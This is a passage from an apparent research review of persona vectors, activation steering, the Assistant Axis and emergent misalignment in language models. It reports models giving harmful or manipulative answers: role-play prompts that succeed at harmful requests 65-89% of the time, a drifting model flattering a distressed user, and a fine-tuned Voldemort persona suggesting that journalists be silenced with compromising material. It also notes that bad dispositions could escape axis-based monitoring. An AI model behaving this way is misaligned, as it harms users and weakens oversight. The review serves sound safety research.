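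| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait | Specificity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 (tool use) | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 (autonomy) | 0.91 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 (autonomy) | 0.40 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 (autonomy) | 0.31 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.75 (tool use) | 0.69 |

No vector had its largest effect on its own trait. The ratio makes two of them look better than they were because it ignores signs. The persistence vector made the model less persistent, and the deference vector made it less deferential. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along one axis, from asking the user to acting on its own.

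Part of this result follows from how Yap defined the scores. As he points out, deference is always 1 minus autonomy, so the two scores always change by equal and opposite amounts, and neither the autonomy vector nor the deference vector could have had a ratio above 1. Deleting the deference score wouldn't change the ratios of the other four vectors, though, so the duplication doesn't explain why they are so low.

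Another problem is that the autonomy score counts a model that does nothing as fully autonomous, because it never asks the user anything. The persistence and risk-taking vectors had the same effect on autonomy, 1.29, which is what the formula gives if 27 of the 50 unsteered runs and all of the steered runs contained no questions to the user, so both vectors probably hit the score's ceiling. Yap reports that they suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, and also reduced the number of turns, so it seems a stretch to call the effect agency.

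Yap argues that the tool-use and risk-taking scores support his conclusion because he counts them separately from the questions, but the scores still depend partly on how many questions the model asks. Each run lasts at most five turns, so a model that stops asking questions has more room for other actions, and Yap includes questions in the total when he computes the share of risky calls. All 35 steered conditions used one of the five trait vectors, so he also had no random vector to show how disturbance alone affects a model that asks questions by default.

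Still, the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors led to many more actions, and the kinds of action differed. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% were web searches. This is some evidence of a shared tendency to act, with smaller differences in how the model acts. Yap found that the vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, but most of them are at different layers, which makes their angles hard to interpret.

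One explanation is that the model makes a single decision, whether to ask or to act, and that many different disturbances can change it. That decision would then be a common cause of nearly all the scores, but we could infer almost nothing from it about the model's character, since a conscientious engineer and a con artist might both act without asking.

Yap also shows that a direction can predict a trait without controlling it. Classifiers trained on the same layer predicted risk-taking and tool use equally well, with an R² of about 0.79 for each. The tool-use vector changed the model's actions, while the risk-taking vector only suppressed them. A classifier can detect something that accompanies a trait but doesn't cause it.

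### Telling a switch from an axis

A common cause doesn't establish a persona, because the cause may be as general as a readiness to act. Beckmann and Butlin, who treat persona vectors as switches for whole repertoires of behavior, predict that steering should fail once the model has committed to a repertoire. In Yap's experiments, steering along an act-or-ask axis changed the model's behavior when applied while the model processed the prompt, but had no effect when applied only while it wrote the answer. This is much as Beckmann and Butlin predict for a persona vector, but the axis isn't a character, so timing alone can't distinguish a persona from a more general disposition.

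How suddenly behavior changes as an intervention gets stronger also doesn't settle whether the intervention flips a switch or moves the model along an axis. Even a purely practical tendency can have a threshold. At moderate strength, Yap's tool-use vector raised the share of tasks in which the model called no tools from 38% to 58%, but at a higher strength it pushed the model into a new mode with more than three times as many tool calls as the unsteered model made. A character can also appear gradually in the averages if it takes over a few more conversations with each increase in strength.

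A better test is to steer a model while it plays different roles. Steering along an axis such as independence should affect each role in its own way, so that a nurse and a burglar both act more independently but remain distinct. Steering that switches the model to a new character should make the nurse and the burglar more alike, because both would begin to express that character's aims and opinions. Researchers could measure this by scoring many traits for each role before and after steering and checking whether the differences between roles shrink.

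The new character should also have traits that the researchers did not build into the vector. Vetter's strongest latent comes fairly close to this. When it was turned up, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, so the character had a self-description as well as a way of behaving. Wang's toxic persona latent produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. But that latent also responds strongly to prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona to get around its rules, and Gemma 3 sometimes added that its suggestions were only hypothetical, as one would expect from a model playing a villain. These latents may therefore only make the model play a role, in which case its own dispositions would remain unknown.

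## Directions, subspaces and separate regions

If a fine-tuned model has taken on a new character and isn't just acting one out, the difference may show up in how its activations are arranged. Beckmann and Butlin set out three hypotheses about that arrangement:

- **Gateway features:** moving along a single direction changes how the model behaves in nearly every context.
- **Persona space:** several such directions together form a space with few dimensions, and a model's general disposition depends on its position in that space.
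- **Persona regions:** the space contains separate regions that the model tends to enter and resists leaving, and each region corresponds to one persona.

Only the last hypothesis would give personas boundaries. If the first two are true and the last is false, models differ in degree, and "the evil persona" refers to a range on a continuum.

### Single directions

The case for gateway features starts from examples like one that Beckmann and Butlin describe. Researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes a whole folder. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model then chose Hitler. The fine-tuning didn't cover dinner guests, so the ability to give that answer must already have been in the weights, and fine-tuning only made it more likely. Beckmann and Butlin infer that a few directions control which of a model's many existing ways of responding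 are active.

The inference about the weights is sound, but the one about directions needs more support, since fine-tuning could also bring out old behaviors through many small, unrelated changes. Beckmann and Butlin point out that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and does almost nothing in late ones, as one would expect if a direction shapes the model's behavior before the late layers. However, few layers remain to process a late change, so late steering should be weak for many concepts unrelated to character.

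Better evidence comes from work by Gilg and colleagues, which Beckmann and Butlin cite, on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the ordinary Assistant, the reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. Under an evil persona, the reading for phishing becomes high. The persona therefore seems to affect how the model evaluates things, as well as how it talks about them.

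### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed map so far of how models represent characters. The researchers studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. One question was how it viewed people who take credit for others' work.

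A judge model then sorted the answers by whether the tested model fully played the role, partly played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations separately over the fully played and partly played answers, and discarded the rest. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

To find the structure in these vectors, they used principal component analysis. Picture each vector as a point in a cloud. The method finds the line along which the points spread out most, then the line perpendicular to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. If λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th line, the first *k* components account for

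(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

of the total variance. The table gives the number of components needed to reach 70%, with some of the roles at each end of the first component.

| Model | Components for 70% | One end of the first component | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | Bohemian, trickster, bard | Engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
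| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | Ghost, hermit, wraith | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

These are small numbers for a space with thousands of dimensions. The roles' positions along the first component were also nearly the same in every model, with correlations above 0.92. Agreement fell quickly for later components. The second component runs from "hive" and "swarm" to "teenager" and "amateur" in Qwen and Llama, but from "chef" and "bartender" to "theorist" and "synthesizer" in Gemma.

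The ordinary Assistant is at the edge of the cloud of characters on the first component and somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

The map's components account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations during ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

### The Assistant Axis

The first component seemed to measure resemblance to the Assistant, so Lu and colleagues built a direction, the Assistant Axis, to measure this explicitly. It is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. The axis and the first component are similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model.

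Steering away from the Assistant made the models take on other identities more readily. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen without steering said it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. With more, it called itself C-17 and said it prayed to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also became theatrical and mystical under extreme steering.

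Activation capping uses the axis to keep a model in character. If **v** is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is a chosen minimum, capping replaces the activation **h** with

**h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0).

Suppose τ is 5. An activation with a reading of 8 along the axis is unchanged, because min(3, 0) is 0. An activation with a reading of 3 gains 2**v** to reach 5. Capping therefore acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant, whereas ordinary steering changes activations whatever their reading. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average reading for ordinary Assistant answers and capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

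The test of capping used prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. Without any intervention, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. This result comes from the best of many settings, chosen using those same tests, so it is something of a best case.

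Models also drift from the Assistant without anyone trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away when the user was emotionally distressed or wanted to discuss whether the AI was conscious. In one such conversation, Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged instead.

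The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant but not which character it has moved toward. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model that has just played a demon is more likely to help with a harmful request than one that has just played an angel. Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant in one turn had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with harmful answers in the next. A reading on the axis could show that a fine-tuned model has left its old character, but showing that it has acquired a new one requires other evidence.

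### What the choice of roles builds in

Principal components depend on the list of roles as well as on the model. Suppose that every role is either professional (+1) or fantastical (−1) on some axis. In a list with 50 of each, the variance along that axis is 1. In a list with 95 professional roles and 5 fantastical ones, the mean is 0.9 and the variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, about a fifth as large, even though the model is the same. Lu's list includes many fantastical roles, such as ghosts, bards and leviathans, so it isn't surprising that the first principal component separates them from consultants.

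Keeping the fully and partly played versions of each role separate may have had a similar effect. They differ mainly in whether the model still calls itself an AI, so the cloud contains many pairs of points that differ in how closely they resemble the Assistant. That alone would help to make resemblance to the Assistant a leading component. However, the group also repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, and the result supports their interpretation: the first component again ran from Assistant-like traits (calm, methodical) to un-Assistant-like ones (flippant, bitter).

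Writing style may also influence the vectors, because they average over the model's own answers, and a bard uses different words from an analyst. When Lu and colleagues gave Gemma's base model the same answers to read, they found nearly identical components and took this as a sign that the structure comes from pretraining. But identical text should also produce similar components if they partly track style. Nadaf's method, which holds the text fixed and changes only the description of the writer, would separate the two explanations.

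The wording of the prompts also affects how widely the activations spread. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that detailed persona descriptions produce activations that lie closer together than those from simple descriptions by age and gender. Mapping a model with detailed biographies would therefore produce a more compact cluster than mapping it with one-line labels.

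The directions with the most variance don't have to be the ones that matter for personality. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B take on the personalities of 406 fictional characters with known Big Five scores. The directions that best predicted the scores were almost perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) rightly calls the leading components of role space "exploratory readouts, not established natural persona categories".

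### Boundaries or popular places

Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three persona regions. They are most confident about the Assistant, which developers deliberately reinforce in post-training and which models leave only under pressure. The other two are the evil persona and a character called Aura. The philosopher David Chalmers gave Aura its name because of the many emails he gets from people who believe a conscious being has emerged in their chats with a language model.

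Two findings support the view that the evil persona occupies a separate region. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on dangerous sports advice develop highly correlated misalignment directions, so different training seems to lead to the same region. Ududec and colleagues also found that a model is hard to steer back once a conversation has brought out the evil persona.

Convergence on the same misalignment direction doesn't show that two models moved the same distance along it. Mukherjee's models seem to have moved many different distances, since their rates of unsafe advice covered almost the full range. The convergence is also incomplete, since removing the insecure-code direction did not help Drake and Eberstadt's medical model.

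A model could be hard to steer back simply because of what is already in the conversation. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the speaker it is simulating is a villain, and every villainous reply multiplies the odds by 3. After six such replies the odds are 729 to 99, a probability of 88%. If a friendly message then divides the odds by 3, the probability is still 71%. The villain is now hard to get rid of because the model has seen a lot of evidence for it, and nothing in this calculation resembles a boundary.

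A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that a model's stored records of its computations on earlier words, which it uses as it writes, can keep it in character. They took a conversation in which Qwen had become Aura and shifted these records toward the Assistant, but only for the words Qwen had written, and without changing the text. They then asked who it was ten times. The unedited model's answers always described it as a ghost in the machine, while the edited model's always described it as a language model. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the average Aura score from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

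In their other experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped the model's activations along the axis only while it was writing. Its activations along the axis while it processed the user's messages hardly changed. They suggest that the axis describes the user during those messages, so the model's persona is active only while it is replying. Both experiments used one model and one kind of conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. If they are right, the model returns to its persona each time it replies, partly by drawing on its own earlier turns, rather than staying in it between replies.

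Lu's data suggest that a model can return to the Assistant fairly easily. The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the Assistant Axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but not the change from its previous position (0.10). If a region were hard to leave, the model's previous position should strongly affect its next one. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who sold inside tips. After enough ordinary requests for explanations, it had moved back to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. The user's messages do depend on the earlier conversation, so the model's history still has some influence. Even so, the tendency to return to the Assistant seems much stronger than this model's tendency to stay in the broker role.

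Clusters on a map of personas also don't show that there are boundaries between them. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) mapped about 2,000 personas in three models. Teachers, doctors and engineers formed dense groups, while fictional characters were more isolated. But steering from one persona to another through neighboring personas produced more coherent characters along the way than steering in a straight line. This is what we would expect if personas formed a continuum that is more densely populated in some regions, at least for characters that a model plays on request.

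A better test would push the model part of the way toward a villain and then let go. Researchers would steer a fresh conversation for a few replies, stop, ask neutral questions, and see where the model settles. On a scale where the Assistant is at 0 and the villain at 1, the hypotheses predict these idealized results:

| Pushed to | A continuum with no preferred places | Only the Assistant attracts | Two separate regions |
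|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The steered replies stay in the conversation and could be enough to keep the model acting as the villain. As a control, an unsteered copy of the model should read the same conversation and answer the same questions. If the copy acts just as villainous, the conversation text is enough to explain the effect. The researchers should also start some runs from the villain's side. If both regions resist departure, leaving one should take a larger push than the one at which the model would otherwise have entered it.

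*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) applies the same idea to models that repeatedly process their own output. It measures how large a change in the text is needed to move a model from one pattern to another.

A test for a boundary inside the model needs an outcome that can vary smoothly. Frising and Balcells asked a steered model to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it best, and its choices changed in steps as the steering got stronger. There are a limited number of ways to pick five statements from ten, so the steps don't imply a boundary.

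### Roles and personas

A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin region. Beckmann and Butlin regard roles as shallow profiles on top of a deeper persona, so the Assistant remains the Assistant while it plays Darwin. One can tell a role from a persona by checking whether the model only says what the character would say or also treats it as true.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this for 15 characters: ten historical figures and five general types from a historical period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that the luminiferous ether transmits light waves. They also wrote false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

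They then trained a truth classifier on the model's activations and scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. To see how committed the model was, they put a false claim in its mouth and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the main results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
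|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful data (emergent misalignment) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a more thorough method that trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself.

The models fine-tuned on 300 answers identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, but they usually backed down when someone challenged the character's false beliefs, often while staying in character. The emergently misaligned model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of ordinary open questions, yet it defended more than half of the false claims the researchers gave it. This difference in defending false claims remained when the character models received as much training as the misaligned ones.

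The comparison is somewhat uneven because the +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, while the +0.05 comes from outdated beliefs such as the ether. On neutral statements, emergent misalignment hardly changed the scores. When a statement carries moral weight, a classifier trained on plain facts might also respond to something other than truth, such as how likely the model is to produce the statement, which harmful training would also raise. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier could be tracking likelihood or coherence. The challenge test doesn't have this problem, and it also separated the misaligned models from the actors. The misaligned Llama defended harmful falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so a general tendency to resist challenges doesn't fully explain its answers.

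The same research group's results for Open Character Training make it harder to draw a sharp line between roles and personas. On the challenge test, Open Character Training produced about as much commitment as emergent misalignment did, but it shifted the truth scores less than half as much. Such an in-between case would be odd if roles and personas were different in kind. Perhaps a role becomes a persona gradually, as more of the model's judgments come to depend on it.

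How a model acquires a character also affects how much of that character shows in its behavior. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used four methods to give GPT-4.1 the character of Voldemort, and each resulting version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version that had only seen biographical examples in its prompt refused to answer, while one of the fine-tuned versions suggested finding something compromising in the journalists' past.

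Conversely, a new name can suggest a new character when tests find little sign of changed values. In an earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute, some misaligned models began calling themselves Thor. Berczi and colleagues used a system prompt to bring Thor back in one of these models. It named itself Thor in all eight tries but refused all 40 harmful requests. However, their measure of changed values mostly counts harmful answers, so a deeply held but harmless persona would look the same as a shallow one. Their Marie Curie persona, for example, fully adopted her identity but scored near zero.

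### Worse characters or worse casting

Suppose that a model plays various characters with different probabilities, and that each character behaves badly at its own rate. If *w*ᵣ is the probability of role *r* and *b*ᵣ is its rate of bad answers, the model's overall rate is

*B* = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*b*ᵣ.

Fine-tuning can raise *B* by making the characters worse (corruption), which raises the *b*ᵣ, or by making the model play bad characters more often (miscasting), which shifts the *w*ᵣ. The persona selection model is mainly a theory of miscasting, since it describes training as a shift of weight among characters that the model can already play.

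An invented example shows how the two can produce the same total:

| Role | Before | After miscasting | After corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 90% of replies, 0% bad | 80% of replies, 0% bad | 90% of replies, 5% bad |
| Satirist | 8% of replies, 5% bad | 8% of replies, 5% bad | 8% of replies, 10% bad |
| Villain | 2% of replies, 50% bad | 12% of replies, 50% bad | 2% of replies, 55% bad |
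| Overall | 1.4% bad | 6.4% bad | 6.4% bad |

The overall rate of bad answers is 6.4% both after miscasting (0 + 0.4 + 6.0) and after corruption (4.5 + 0.8 + 1.1). A researcher who measures only this rate has one equation and six unknowns, so many combinations would fit. After miscasting, the villain gives 94% of the bad answers and the Assistant gives none. After corruption, the Assistant gives 70% of them. Only the miscast model has a distinct evil persona that appears more often than it used to.

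One way to tell corruption from miscasting is to ask the model to play each role and measure its rate of bad answers. Corruption should raise the rate for the nurse and the librarian too, while miscasting should not. But the model may play a nurse differently when asked to than when it takes on the role unprompted. Scoring several traits within the same conversation would also help, since miscasting should concentrate the bad traits in a few conversations.

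The activations might also help distinguish corruption from miscasting. Corruption should move every role's vector, while miscasting should mainly move the model's default answers toward other characters. But harmless fine-tuning might also move every vector, so such a shift would not prove corruption.

The calculation also assumes that the roles stay distinct, which may not be true. Costa and Vicente measured how spread out 1,000 persona prompts were in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They used the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are again the variances along the principal components. If two components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. If one of the two has nine times the variance of the other, the ratio is about 1.2. The ratio was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code, most clearly in the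 final layers. They trained only one model on each dataset. If the result holds up, harmful training makes the roles more alike, and it is less clear which role gave an answer than the formula requires.

### How many dimensions

Lu's study found 4 to 19 components, which suggests that personas have a simple structure and would be easier to monitor or correct, but the count depends on the method. The 70% threshold is a convention, and a rare but dangerous disposition could easily lie in the other 30% of the variance. The analysis also could not have found more than 462 dimensions, because it used at most 463 vectors.

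Xu and colleagues needed between 200 and 500 principal components to keep 99% of the variance among their 2,000 personas. They also estimated that the personas lie on a curved surface with only 15 to 23 dimensions. Both figures can be true, just as a crumpled sheet of paper has a two-dimensional surface but takes up three dimensions. The larger figure matters for a researcher who wants to steer or project out a persona with straight directions.

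A structure of about a thousand dimensions would therefore be compatible with everything measured so far. It would be tiny compared with the trillions of weights in a large model, and researchers might be able to study it systematically. But it would be large enough for a disposition to go undetected. Holding a model in place along one axis, or ten, would cover only a small part of the space, and training that corrected those axes could push the bad behavior into others.

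Larger models may also have more dimensions. In Lu's study, the number of components rose with model size, from 4 at 27 billion parameters to 19 at 70 billion. The study covered only three models, each from a different developer, which is too few to establish a trend. But today's leading models are larger than all three, so they may have even more dimensions.

Models seem to acquire some of these dimensions early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits from 17 snapshots of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, taken during training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from these early snapshots could still steer the finished chat model, so post-training must have kept at least part of what the model learned in pretraining.

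The trait directions developed at different times during pretraining. The evil direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous direction had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference to evil being common and simple in online text and humor being harder to learn. If a single direction represented good and bad character, the traits would have developed together.

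The directions also kept changing. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. That is still far higher than two random directions would have, and was evidently enough for steering to work. But a direction that can steer the model is not necessarily the one the model uses, as with the skeptic vectors that reduced sycophancy.
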